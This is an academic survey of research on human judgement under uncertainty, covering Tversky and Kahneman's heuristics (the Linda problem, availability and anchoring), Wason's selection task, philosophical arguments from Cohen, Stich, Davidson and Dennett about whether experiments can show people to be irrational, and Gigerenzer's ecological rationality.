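In another problem, an urn holds red and white balls, two thirds of them one colour and one third the other. One person draws 4 red balls and 1 white, and another draws 12 red and 8 white. Most people think the first person has much stronger evidence that the urn is mostly red, because 80% of the balls he drew are red, compared with 60% of the other person's. But each red ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red, and each white ball halves them. If the odds start out even, the smaller sample raises them to 2³, or 8 to 1, and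 the larger one to 2⁴, or 16 to 1.

People also expect short sequences of chance events to look random. They think six coin tosses are more likely to come out as heads, tails, heads, tails, tails, heads than as three heads followed by three tails, although the two sequences are equally probable. The gambler's fallacy, the belief that black is due after a long run of red at roulette, comes from the same expectation. Later spins make the run of red a smaller part of the total, but black does not become more likely in order to correct it.

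A related mistake can affect how people treat one another. Experienced flight instructors noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise for a very smooth landing and better after harsh criticism of a rough one. They concluded that criticism works and praise does harm. But a very good or very bad landing is partly luck, so the next one is likely to be closer to average whatever the instructor says. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean.

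### The Linda problem

Adding detail to a description can make it more representative but never more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) used this to create problems in which resemblance conflicts with the conjunction rule. Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Eight statements about her present life follow. One is that she is a bank teller, and another, the joint statement, is that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist.

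In the within-subject version, each person ranked all eight statements by probability. Most ranked the joint statement above "bank teller", whether or not they had studied statistics:

| Group | Number of people | Share who broke the conjunction rule |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates with no statistics | 88 | 89% |
| Graduate and medical students with some statistics | 53 | 90% |
| Doctoral students in decision science | 32 | 85% |

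In the between-subject version, some people ranked a list containing the joint statement, and others ranked a list containing its two parts separately. Among undergraduates, the average rank was 3.3 for the joint statement and 4.4 for "bank teller", where 1 is the most probable. These averages were the same as in the within-subject version, so seeing both statements made no difference. Tversky and Kahneman had expected people who saw both to notice the overlap and apply the rule.

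They then made the comparison more obvious by showing 142 undergraduates only the two critical statements, and 85% still called the joint one more probable. To check whether people were taking "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", the experimenters asked 119 others to rate the likelihood of each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives no reason to read it that way. Of these, 82% rated the joint statement higher. When another 60 people chose a statement to bet on for a possible prize of $10, the share who picked the joint one fell to 56%.

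The error almost vanished when people had no description of Linda and knew only that she was a 31-year-old woman. Nearly all of them then ranked the joint statement below each of its parts. This supports the representativeness explanation, because it suggests that the error came from Linda's resemblance to a feminist and not simply from the word "and".

Tversky and Kahneman call a judgement a fallacy only if most people who make it would accept, after a suitable explanation, that they had made a real error and should have known better. By this test, the usual choices in Allais' problem are not clearly a fallacy, since Allais himself defended them. The evidence on whether the error in the Linda problem meets the test is mixed. Of 58 undergraduates who compared two arguments, 65% preferred the one based on resemblance over the correct one. One participant who accepted the rule said, "I thought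 you only asked for my opinion", which leaves some doubt about what question he had been answering. The error was also much less common in a similar problem about a health survey when the experimenters asked for numbers of people instead of percentages.

### Availability

People judge by availability when they estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A person might assess the risk of a heart attack in middle age by thinking of acquaintances who have had one. Common things are usually easier to recall than rare ones, so this tends to work. But fame, vividness and recency also make things easier to recall. Someone who has just seen an overturned car will think for a while that accidents are more likely.

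Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people listened to a list of well-known men and women and then judged whether it had contained more men or more women. In some lists the men were more famous, and in others the women were. For each list, people wrongly judged that the sex with the more famous names was more numerous.

Availability can also lead people to break the conjunction rule. In the 1983 experiments, Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect to find in four pages of a novel. The median estimate was 13.4. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median was only 4.7. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but words are much easier to think of by their ending than by their sixth letter.

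Associations between ideas can also distort what people think they have seen. The psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman showed people drawings attributed to imaginary patients, along with each patient's diagnosis. Afterwards people greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes, even when the two had gone together less often than chance would predict. Clinicians who used such drawings as a test held the same unfounded belief, so the experiment suggests how such a belief can survive years of professional experience.

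### Anchoring

In anchoring, people start from an initial number and adjust it to reach an estimate. It makes sense to begin with a relevant figure, such as last year's sales when estimating this year's. But people usually adjust too little, so their estimates stay too close to the starting point, even when it is plainly irrelevant.

Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

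People can also supply their own anchor. High school students had five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product in ascending order. They could multiply only the first few numbers and then guess the product from that result. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending one, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel found a pattern that Tversky and Kahneman explain in the same way. She let people choose between bets on coloured marbles:

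- drawing a red marble once from a bag in which half the marbles are red, with a probability of 0.5
- drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% are red, replacing it each time, with a probability of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48
- drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag in which 10% are red, again with replacement, with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.52

Most people preferred the run of seven to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one success in seven tries, so in both comparisons they chose the less likely event. On the anchoring account, they start from the chance of success on each draw, 90% or 10%, and adjust too little. The same tendency would make people overestimate the chance that a project will succeed when every stage must succeed, and underestimate the chance that a machine will fail when any one of its many parts can make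 it fail.

Anchoring may also contribute to overconfidence. Several investigators asked people for ranges they were 98% sure contained some unknown quantity. In most studies, the true value fell outside the range about 30% of the time, instead of 2%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from their best guess and do not move far enough from it in either direction.

### Wason's selection task

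People also make systematic mistakes in deductive reasoning. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966, four cards show A, T, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. The cards to turn over are therefore the A, which might have an odd number on the back, and the 7, which might have a vowel. The 4 is irrelevant, because the rule allows any letter on its other side. But *The study of statistical intuitions* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1982) reports that most people choose the A and the 4.

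Kahneman and Tversky distinguish two explanations for a failure to follow a rule of reasoning. In an error of application, a person knows and accepts the rule but fails to use it. In an error of comprehension, she does not recognise that the rule is valid. This distinction resembles the one between performance and competence.

They give an example of the first kind from squash, which people can play to 9 or 15 points. Most of the players they asked thought the length of the game made no difference to the better player's chances. When told that an upset is less likely in a large sample of points than in a small one, nearly all agreed at once that the better player should prefer the longer game. The players understood the effect of sample size but had not thought of a squash game as a sample.

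The card task looks more like an error of comprehension. Wason and the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird showed people the consequences of their choices and pointed out the inconsistencies, but this did little to improve their later answers. Yet people who failed with the letters and numbers had no trouble testing the rule that a sealed envelope must have a five-cent stamp, which has the same logical form. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people lack a general rule for testing such statements but are not blind to the correct principle. The rules of inference people can use depend on the content of the problem.

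### The comparison with visual illusions

Kahneman and Tversky study errors of judgement because they can reveal how judgement normally works, just as psychologists study visual illusions to understand perception and forgetting to understand memory. For example, when two figures in a photograph are the same size on the page, the one that seems further away looks larger. People make this mistake because they see the picture as a scene with depth, and seeing depth allows them to judge the sizes of real objects.

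The comparison reflects Tversky and Kahneman's view that the same mental processes produce both correct and incorrect judgements. It is meant to rule out the common view that people reason soundly until something interferes. Tversky and Kahneman did not share the statistician Dennis Lindley's optimistic view that inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out. But they also denied that their focus on errors implies that people are "perceptually or cognitively inept", just as optical illusions do not imply that people see badly.

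Errors of reasoning differ from visual illusions in two important ways. A ruler can settle whether two lines are equally long, but there is often no independent measure of how probable an event is, so experimenters have to test whether a person's judgements are consistent with one another. People also find errors of reasoning more embarrassing than illusions, because these errors seem avoidable. In this respect they resemble the mistake about the sun in Spinoza's example, since a person need not believe the misleading impression even if it persists.

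### Answering an easier question

In 2002 Kahneman and the psychologist Shane Frederick proposed a general account of heuristics called attribute substitution. A person who has to judge one attribute of something, such as its probability, instead judges another that comes to mind more readily, such as its similarity to a stereotype. She then gives the result as her answer, usually without noticing the switch. The strongest evidence comes from problems like Tom W. and Linda, in which one group ranks a list by probability, another group ranks it by similarity, and the two produce almost the same order.

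Substitution also affects judgements that don't involve probability. Kahneman cites a study in which students said how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first, apparently because students used their feelings about dating to judge their lives as a whole. In another study, people said how much their households would pay to save migratory birds from drowning. The average amounts were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. On Kahneman's account, people respond to the thought of a typical drowning bird, which is the same however many there are.

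The new account no longer covers anchoring. A number on a wheel makes some answers to the question about African countries come to mind more easily, but it does not replace that question with a different one.

Kahneman combined attribute substitution with a distinction between two kinds of thinking, which the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West had labelled System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, while System 2 is slower, takes effort and can follow explicit rules. System 1 produces impressions, which people can use System 2 to accept, adjust or reject. On this account, a mistake requires both a misleading impression and a failure to correct it.

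Frederick illustrated this with a puzzle about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together. The bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the problem is to find the price of the ball. The first answer that occurs to nearly everyone is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Frederick found that 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan gave a wrong answer. They could have checked their answers in a moment, so the results show how readily people accept a plausible first thought.

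Kahneman claims that people make intuitive errors unless careful thinking prevents them. He argues that researchers can test this claim, which may sound circular, by interfering with careful thinking. If people must keep several digits in mind while they answer, for example, their judgements should move closer to the intuitive ones. He cites studies in which time pressure, a second task and even a good mood made people worse at correcting their first impressions.

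The account is weaker at predicting new cases. Kahneman acknowledges that it doesn't specify which heuristic people will use in a given situation. Unless researchers measure the supposed substitute separately, as they did in the Tom W. study, they could explain almost any mistake afterwards by naming an easier question that people might have answered.

### Errors by trained people

Expertise does not reliably protect people from these errors. In 1971 Tversky and Kahneman reported that experienced research psychologists, despite knowing the relevant statistics, put far too much faith in results from small samples when they judged intuitively. Such intuitions led the psychologists to use samples that were too small in their own research.

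Tversky and Kahneman also tested 103 physicians. One problem described a woman with a blood clot in the lung, which commonly causes shortness of breath but very rarely partial paralysis. The physicians tended to rank the two symptoms together as more likely than partial paralysis. Across five such problems, they broke the conjunction rule in an average of 91% of direct comparisons. Of the 62 physicians who were asked, 60 said they had taken "partial paralysis" to be one symptom among possibly several, so they had not misread it as the patient's only symptom. When the experimenters discussed the mistake with another group of physicians, most seemed surprised and dismayed.

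Professional forecasters made a similar mistake at a congress in Istanbul in 1982. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be broken off. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion seemed a plausible cause of the break, so including it made the scenario more convincing, even though adding a second event could only make the scenario less likely.

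The medical test problem described earlier comes from a study at Harvard Medical School. Samuels and colleagues report that only 18% of the staff and students who took part gave an answer close to the correct 2%, while 45% said 95%.

Training helps when the relevant rule is easy to spot. Doctoral students in decision science did no better than beginners when the two critical statements about Linda were part of a longer list. But when 64 social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated just the two statements, only 36% broke the conjunction rule. Kahneman concludes that training leaves the intuition in place but makes people better at correcting it when something reminds them to.

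Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people fail to learn statistical rules from everyday experience because they rarely sort it in a way that would reveal them. For example, average word length varies more from line to line than from page to page, which illustrates the effect of sample size, but readers do not keep track of it. People also do not usually keep the records they would need to check their calibration.

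### How much the evidence supports

Samuels and colleagues identify two core claims of the heuristics-and-biases tradition: that people's intuitive judgements regularly depart from the proper norms on many probability problems, and that heuristics such as representativeness explain many of these departures. They distinguish both from the much stronger claim that untrained people have only faulty heuristics for dealing with uncertainty.

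Some writers have come close to the stronger claim. In 1976 Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein wrote that humans had not had the opportunity to evolve an intellect that could deal conceptually with uncertainty. The cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini called humanity "a species that is uniformly probability-blind". Kahneman and Tversky contributed to this impression in 1973, when they wrote that people do not appear to follow the calculus of chance and instead rely on a limited number of heuristics. A year later they concluded from the hospital problem that people evidently have no intuition for the effect of sample size.

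Tversky and Kahneman (1981) later clarified in *Judgments Of and By Representativeness* that using this heuristic "does not preclude the use of other procedures". They said that their early studies had given rise to an "extreme hypothesis" that some judgements of probability depend on representativeness alone. They now thought most of the data supported a "more moderate hypothesis" that such judgements are highly sensitive to representativeness but not completely dominated by it. Even the extreme hypothesis covered only some judgements, so it did not imply that people have no other tools. In 1982 Kahneman and Tversky added that it was "simply not the case" that people get every problem involving sample size or base rates wrong.

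Their own experiments also count against the stronger claim. In the engineer and lawyer study, people who received no description of the man used the base rate correctly. The squash players accepted the argument from sample size as soon as they heard it. Tversky and Kahneman also note that even people without statistical training can calculate odds in simple games of chance.

The core claims do not establish how often people go wrong in ordinary life. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce conjunction errors, and they warn that the results are not an unbiased estimate of how common such errors are. They suspect that the tendency to overrate representative events is considerably more common than conjunction errors themselves. Someone can greatly overestimate the chance that Linda is a feminist bank teller and still put it below the chance that she is a bank teller. But showing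 that the estimate is too high would require knowing the true probability, which nobody can find out in Linda's case. By 2003 Kahneman thought that most behaviour is intuitive, skilled and successful, though he based this on casual observation because nobody could measure precisely how often intuitive judgements need correction.

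## The philosophical argument that experiments cannot show people to be irrational

Tversky and Kahneman judged their participants by the rules of logic and probability. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1981), in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, argued that those rules get their authority from the intuitions of ordinary people, and concluded that no experiment could show that ordinary people reason by the wrong rules. The journal Behavioral and Brain Sciences (1981) printed his paper with 29 commentaries, and Cohen (1987) was still replying to critics six years later in *What are the foundations of normative theories about human reasoning?* Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett reached a similar conclusion from the way people interpret one another, arguing that nobody can have beliefs without being largely rational.

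### Reflective equilibrium

Cohen's argument relies on a method that the philosopher Nelson Goodman described in *Fact, Fiction and Forecast* (1954). Goodman was responding to David Hume's puzzle about what justifies the belief that bread will nourish people tomorrow, given that it has nourished them in the past. Goodman thought one should first ask what a justification would look like, and he began with deduction. In his view, a particular inference is justified if it follows valid rules, and the rules are valid if they fit the inferences people actually make and accept. When the two conflict, people give up either a rule that leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept or an inference that breaks a rule they are unwilling to change.

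For example, a woman might accept the rule that whatever has always happened will go on happening. She then notices that she has woken up every morning of her life, and that by this rule she will live for ever. She rejects that conclusion, so she has to change the rule.

Goodman admitted that this procedure looks circular, but he argued that "in the agreement achieved lies the only justification needed for either". He thought the same of inferences from past to future, so the belief about bread is justified if it follows rules that fit accepted practice. John Rawls, who used a similar method in ethics, called the resulting agreement reflective equilibrium.

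### Cohen's argument

Cohen combined this method with a comparison between reasoning and grammar. Chomsky had introduced the distinction between competence and performance in the study of grammar. Linguists work out a speaker's competence, the unconscious rules of her grammar, partly from her intuitions about particular sentences, but these intuitions also depend on memory and attention, so they are an imperfect guide. Samuels and colleagues give the example "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing". It sounds like nonsense but may well be grammatical: he wanted something, it cost a certain sum, and what that sum would buy in Germany was amazing. Clauses nested this way are hard to hold in short-term memory, so a speaker who rejects the sentence may be making an error of performance.

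Cohen thought that people have a similar competence for judging inferences. His argument comes to this:

1. A theory of how people ought to reason gets its authority from people's intuitions about particular inferences. It is the simplest set of principles that fits most of them.
2. A psychological theory of people's competence in reasoning has to account for the same intuitions, and it idealises them in the same way.
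3. So the two theories contain the same principles, and the competence of normal people cannot conflict with the norms.
4. So when normal people break a norm, the fault lies in their performance.

Cohen used "intuition" to mean an immediate and untutored inclination to judge something, such as that a conclusion follows from its premises. A few intuitions may fail to fit the theory, just as real gases depart slightly from the ideal gas laws. But if psychologists claimed to have found a competence that conflicts with the norms, Cohen would reply that they had found a reason to revise the norms.

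He wrote that people's competence is rational "however often faulted in performance", so his argument is compatible with frequent and predictable mistakes. He was arguing against the pessimistic interpretation of the experiments, that people make these mistakes because they lack the right rules.

### Four explanations of the experiments

Cohen sorted the experimental results into four groups:

- Some experiments reveal genuine illusions, in which people have the right rule but something about the task misleads them. Cohen saw Wason's selection task in this way.
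- Some reveal only that people have not learned certain mathematics or science. Mistakes about sample size, as in the hospital problem, could belong here.
- In some, the experimenters apply a correct norm in the wrong way and so find a fallacy where there is none. They might, for instance, misunderstand how participants read the question.
- In others, the experimenters use the wrong norm. Cohen made this complaint about some of the research on base rates, including a problem about a taxi accident that the philosopher Isaac Levi took up in his commentary.

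Kahneman complained in his commentary that Cohen allowed for only two kinds of error, pardonable ones by participants and unpardonable ones by psychologists.

The selection task shows how hard it can be to choose between such explanations. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) reports that only 5 of 128 university students solved one abstract version, while 22 of 24 people solved a version about stamps on envelopes. On Cohen's view, the success with stamps shows that people have the rule and that abstract material hides its relevance. Kahneman and Tversky concluded from the same contrast that people lack a general rule.

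Ignorance is harder to fit into Cohen's theory. If people have never learned that small samples vary more than large ones, that principle does not seem to be part of their competence. Cohen could say that it follows from simpler principles they do accept, and that they lack only the mathematics to derive it. But their competence would then include every consequence of those principles, most of which no untrained person could use.

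### Can people endorse a fallacy on reflection?

Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, had already argued that reflective equilibrium is not enough to justify a rule, because some people would accept plainly bad rules even after thinking about them. A gambler might well accept the gambler's fallacy, the rule that an outcome becomes more likely the longer it fails to appear. Henry Coppée, a professor of philosophy, endorsed this rule in a logic textbook whose revised edition appeared in 1874. He wrote that if a face of a die has not come up in very many throws, "the chances of its coming up are stronger and stronger".

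Another of their examples concerns judgements about whether a treatment works. Suppose that the records of a clinic look like this:

| | Cured | Not cured |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 |
| Not treated | 287 | 41 |

The recovery rate was 87.5% for both treated and untreated patients. Many people still conclude from such data that the treatment helps, because so many treated patients recovered. According to Stich and Nisbett, participants in such experiments are willing to endorse the bad rule behind this conclusion, that if B often follows A, then A makes B more likely.

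A defender of Goodman could reply that people give up such rules when someone shows them the problem. Stich and Nisbett agree that this often happens. When they ask people who accept the gambler's fallacy how a die could make up for past throws if those throws have no effect on later ones, most have no answer. But they also made a few people doubt their rejection of the fallacy, by arguing that a fair coin must produce extra tails after a run of heads if the totals are to even out. For moral reasons, they stopped before converting anyone. They infer that reflection has no unique outcome, because a person may end up with a good or bad rule depending on who guides her.

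The argument about extra tails contains a mistake that a patient person could find. If ten heads are followed by 1,000 tosses that split evenly, 510 of the 1,010 tosses are heads, or about 50.5%, so the share moves close to half without any extra tails. Someone who thought for long enough might therefore settle on the right rule. But a defender of Goodman cannot assume that she would. He also cannot count only reflection that ends in the right rule, because he would then need a way to identify that rule other than reflective equilibrium.

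The evidence that people endorse fallacies on reflection is weak, as Stich and Nisbett acknowledge. They rely partly on anecdotes and on guesses about what careful studies would find. Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, argues that this weakness doesn't matter much. If being justified just means being in reflective equilibrium, then a person who accepted the gambler's fallacy on reflection would be justified in using it. Most people would deny that, so the possibility of such a person counts against the definition.

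This objection does not apply if reflective equilibrium is only evidence that a rule is good. But Cohen's argument then still fails, because evidence can mislead. Cohen compared intuitions to the meter readings that physicists use, and said that a theory of good reasoning is no more about intuitions than physics is about meter readings. But meters can all be wrong in the same direction, and the comparison suggests that intuitions can be too.

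### Whose intuitions count?

Cohen's argument also requires normal people to share the same competence for reasoning. Stich thinks the comparison with grammar suggests otherwise. A French speaker and a Korean speaker have very different linguistic competences, and neither is the correct one. If people also differ in their competence for reasoning, Cohen's method would yield several conflicting theories of how to reason. Cohen could say that each theory is right for the people whose intuitions it fits, or that the majority's theory is right for everyone. Stich rejects both answers because either could count a stupid way of reasoning as correct. Most people overlook regression toward the mean, for instance, and he concludes that they reason badly about it.

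It is uncertain whether people differ in their competence at reasoning. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, cite research by Christopher Jepson, David Krantz and Nisbett that found marked differences in how well untrained university students applied statistical principles to everyday problems. But people with the same competence can perform differently, so these results do not settle the matter. In 1985 Stich thought it extremely plausible that people differ substantially in competence, but in 1999 he and his co-authors wrote that it was not clear whether there were significant differences. Cohen suggested briefly that competence in reasoning may be innate, which would explain why everyone has the same one, but this is a claim about human psychology and he would need evidence for it.

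The history of mathematics is a further difficulty for Cohen's argument. Thagard and Nisbett point out that methods of inference have clearly improved over the past 400 years, while nobody would say that English grammar has. Modern logic can assess arguments that Aristotle's logic could not, and the modern concept of probability is only about 300 years old. Many of the new rules conflicted with untutored intuition, and people came to trust the rules. A defender of Cohen might answer that mathematicians derived these rules from simpler intuitions that everyone shares. That may be true of the mathematics of sampling, but people still had to use some of their intuitions to correct others, and most people have never done so.

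One way to deal with this is to require wide reflective equilibrium, in which a person's rules must also fit her other beliefs, including those about psychology and the nature of knowledge. Another is to count only experts' considered judgements. Stich and Nisbett first proposed that a rule is justified if it is in reflective equilibrium for the recognised experts on that kind of inference. This explains why a gambler is wrong to trust his own rule even after careful thought.

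Stich and Nisbett then rejected their own proposal, because someone who says "I know the experts reject this principle, but it is justified" may be foolish but does not contradict himself, as he would if "justified" meant "accepted by the experts". They suggested instead that people who call a rule justified mean that it fits the reflective practice of whichever group they themselves think appropriate. When people disagree about the group, Stich and Nisbett think the dispute may have no rational solution and may resemble a political one. This is a serious drawback, because it leaves a psychologist with little to say to a gambler who prefers the judgement of other gamblers. Rysiew, drawing partly on Stein, favours combining the two changes, so that the relevant equilibrium would be that of experts who also take account of statistics and of research on how people think.

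Cohen's conclusion no longer follows if the theory of how people ought to reason gives weight to experts or to science, because that theory would then draw on statistical knowledge that most people lack, while the theory of their competence would not. The two theories could then differ, and experiments could show by how much.

### The argument from interpretation

Davidson and Dennett begin with how an observer works out what someone believes, and they do not need to claim that the norms come from ordinary intuitions. When a man looks at dark clouds and picks up his umbrella, an observer concludes that he expects rain and wants to stay dry. But this explains what he did only if he draws obvious conclusions from his beliefs. If he might just as well have left the umbrella at home because of the same belief and desire, his behaviour would be no guide to what he thinks.

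W. V. Quine had made a similar point about translation. If a translator's dictionary makes the speakers of an unfamiliar language assert obvious contradictions, the dictionary is probably wrong. Philosophers call the advice to avoid such interpretations the principle of charity. Davidson held that to understand other people "we must count them right in most matters".

Dennett's version is stronger. He holds that when we describe something as having beliefs and desires, we treat it as an intentional system, which has the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses, needs and history, and acts rationally on them. Dennett thinks that when a person contradicts himself, no coherent description of his beliefs is available. Stich infers that, on this view, a system that reasoned irrationally would not be reasoning at all, because inference is a process that produces new beliefs and only a rational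 system can have beliefs.

Stich replies with an example from a version of Wason's task. Participants saw four cards, each with one half covered, and had to say which covered halves they needed to see to find out whether every card with a circle on the left had a circle on the right. Many asked to see only the right half of the card that showed a circle on the left. The experimenters then uncovered another card, which had a circle on the left and none on the right. Many participants agreed that this card made the rule false but still insisted that they had not needed to see it. Anyone can understand what these people believed and see that their beliefs were inconsistent.

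Stich proposes that when we ascribe beliefs to someone, we assume only that he is similar to us in the relevant ways. This also explains why Quine's translator would distrust her dictionary, because hardly anyone can imagine sincerely asserting a blatant contradiction. But most people can easily imagine choosing the wrong card or ranking the statements about Linda in the wrong order. If people understand one another partly because they make the same mistakes, successful interpretation does not prove that they reason well.

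According to Stich, Davidson's view is closer to this view than to Dennett's, since Davidson requires an interpreter to share most of a speaker's beliefs. Davidson then tries to show that most beliefs must be true by imagining an interpreter who knows everything and has only true beliefs. To understand human beings, this interpreter would have to share most of their beliefs, so most of those beliefs would have to be true. Stich answers that nothing guarantees that such an interpreter could understand human beings. The interpreter could do so only if most of their beliefs were true, which is what Davidson set out to prove.

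### How much irrationality charity allows

Thagard and Nisbett distinguish five principles of charity, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not give any special preference in advance to the interpretation that they are irrational.
3. Do not judge them irrational without an empirically supported account of what they are doing when they break the norms.
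4. Judge them irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
5. Never judge them irrational.

Only a principle as strong as the last would make it impossible for experiments to reveal irrationality. Thagard and Nisbett think it would lead to bad interpretations. Hegel wrote that a moving thing is "here and not here" at the same moment. He was deliberately challenging the principle that contradictions cannot be true, so a translator who removed the contradiction would misrepresent him. Thagard and Nisbett also describe apparent contradictions in the religious beliefs of the Nuer people of East Africa, but Hegel is the more convincing case because a translator's poor knowledge of German cannot explain the contradiction.

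They recommend the third principle, and some of the experiments satisfy it. In the Tom W. study, rankings by probability closely matched rankings by similarity, which is good evidence that people were judging by similarity instead of using base rates. An experimenter who found a wrong answer but had no idea how people had reached it would not yet be entitled to call them irrational.

Thagard and Nisbett accept that charity is easier to justify for choices, because many hidden beliefs and desires can lead to an action. A gambler who accepts a losing bet may be paying for amusement. But they think a psychologist who offers this explanation should have independent evidence for it, since otherwise almost any choice could be made to look rational.

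Even Davidson's demand allows for many errors. A woman who ranks the statements about Linda incorrectly must still believe that banks employ people, that Linda is a person, that feminists hold certain opinions, and many other ordinary things, or she could not understand the question. She can therefore be right in most matters and still be wrong about nearly every problem that involves probability. Rysiew makes a similar argument that a person may need to follow some of the Standard Picture's rules of inference to have beliefs, but that there is no reason to think she must follow all or even most of them. Charity is mainly a reason not to attribute inexplicable errors to people, and heuristics make many errors easy to explain.

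### Natural selection

Dennett also argues that we should expect people to be rational because evolution would have eliminated creatures that were not. He has written that natural selection "guarantees that most of an organism's beliefs will be true". Stich divides this argument into two claims and rejects both. The first is that natural selection favours ways of reasoning that usually produce true beliefs, and the second is that such ways of reasoning are rational.

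Stich answers the first claim with experiments in which the psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After a single episode the rats avoided the flavour, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. Stich suspects that most illnesses of wild rats have nothing to do with unusual food. If so, a rat that avoids an unusual flavour because it later fell ill is usually mistaken. He has no figures for this, but his argument requires only that it be possible. Avoiding safe food may do a rat very little harm, while eating poison can kill it, so natural selection could favour a rule that is usually wrong.

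Stich's example against the second claim is a species of toad that learns from one experience to avoid a noxious millipede, but will swallow metal pellets rolled past it until it is full of them. The toad's way of deciding what to eat generally works, but Stich is inclined to call it the wrong way to judge pellets. He concedes that it is unclear what would count as rational for a toad. But people also use methods in situations where those methods don't work, for example when they assume that a disease must have a cause that resembles it.

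### What remains of the argument

In *Without Good Reason*, Stein examines the arguments from charity, reflective equilibrium and evolution at length and rejects all three, according to a review in Times Higher Education. He concludes that cognitive science has to answer the question of human rationality, because the analysis of concepts cannot. By 2008 most philosophers seem to have agreed with him at least that these arguments place no significant limit on how irrational people might be. Rysiew describes this as the consensus.

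Cohen's first premise is partly right. It is hard to see how anyone could defend a rule of inference without relying at some point on inferences that seem right, so intuitions are indispensable as evidence. But untutored intuitions do not have the final say, and without the claim that they do, Cohen cannot show that a theory of competence must match the norms.

Stich also keeps the distinction between competence and performance, but as a hypothesis that needs testing. He adopts a method suggested by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which psychologists combine a guess about the rules a mind contains with independently supported theories of memory, attention and other influences, and ask which combination best explains what people do. Fodor had ordinary logic in mind, but Stich notes that the same method could reveal a mind with a defective logic. If psychologists had to invent a new kind of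 interference to explain every regular error, the better explanation would be that people lack the correct rule.

A weaker form of charity is still useful as advice about method. Hahn (2026), in *Human Rationality in Research*, notes that rationality is both part of the method of cognitive science and a subject it studies empirically. An experimenter who gets a surprising answer can sensibly start by looking for a reasonable interpretation and checking whether people misread the question, but the reasonable interpretation can turn out to be false.

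If competence is partly acquired, as Stich believes, education may improve it. Thagard and Nisbett cite research in which training improved people's statistical reasoning about everyday problems. They also warn that psychologists who assume everyone is already rational will have no reason to look for the errors that teaching could correct.

Experiments can even show that people are wrong by their own considered judgement. Tversky and Kahneman's test for a fallacy was whether people would admit the mistake once it was explained, which gives ordinary reflection much of the authority that Cohen wanted it to have. The squash players admitted their mistake at once, and Cohen could fairly call it an error of performance. It is harder to explain the participants who went on defending their choice of card after seeing the counterexample. They may have the right rule but be unable to see that it applies,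 or they may lack the rule, and only further experiments could show which.

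## The ecological view that simple rules suit their surroundings

Cohen and his critics asked which rules of reasoning people have. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on decision-making, thought that nobody can judge a rule without looking at where people use it. He compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, whose cutting nobody could explain by studying only one blade. One blade is the mind, with its limited memory and computing power, and the other is the structure of the environment.

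Simon gave the example of an ant walking across a beach. Its path looks complicated, but most of the complexity comes from the pebbles and puddles in its way, and a simple rule for getting round obstacles could produce it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon also thought that some of an animal's own limits, such as its top speed, could count as part of the environment to which its decisions must adapt.

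In the 1990s Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed Simon's idea into a programme of research on ecological rationality. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, illustrate it with a baseball player catching a high ball. To calculate where the ball will land, he would need to know its speed, angle and spin, the air resistance and the wind. Instead he fixes his eyes on the ball, starts running, and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. This brings him to the place where the ball comes down. The pilots who landed a crippled airliner on the Hudson River used the same rule deliberately to work out that they could not reach a runway. Because people can use heuristics deliberately, Gigerenzer, unlike Kahneman, does not assign them to the fast and automatic System 1.

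Tversky and Kahneman agreed that heuristics are usually useful, but treated them as substitutes for a correct calculation. Many psychologists have assumed that people who use heuristics give up some accuracy to save effort. Gigerenzer denies that this trade-off always exists. He claims that a simple rule can be more accurate than a method that uses more information, even when gathering and processing that information takes no time or effort. He also complains that words like "representativeness" are only labels. He wants researchers to state each heuristic as a series of steps that a computer could follow, so that they can find out where it succeeds and fails.

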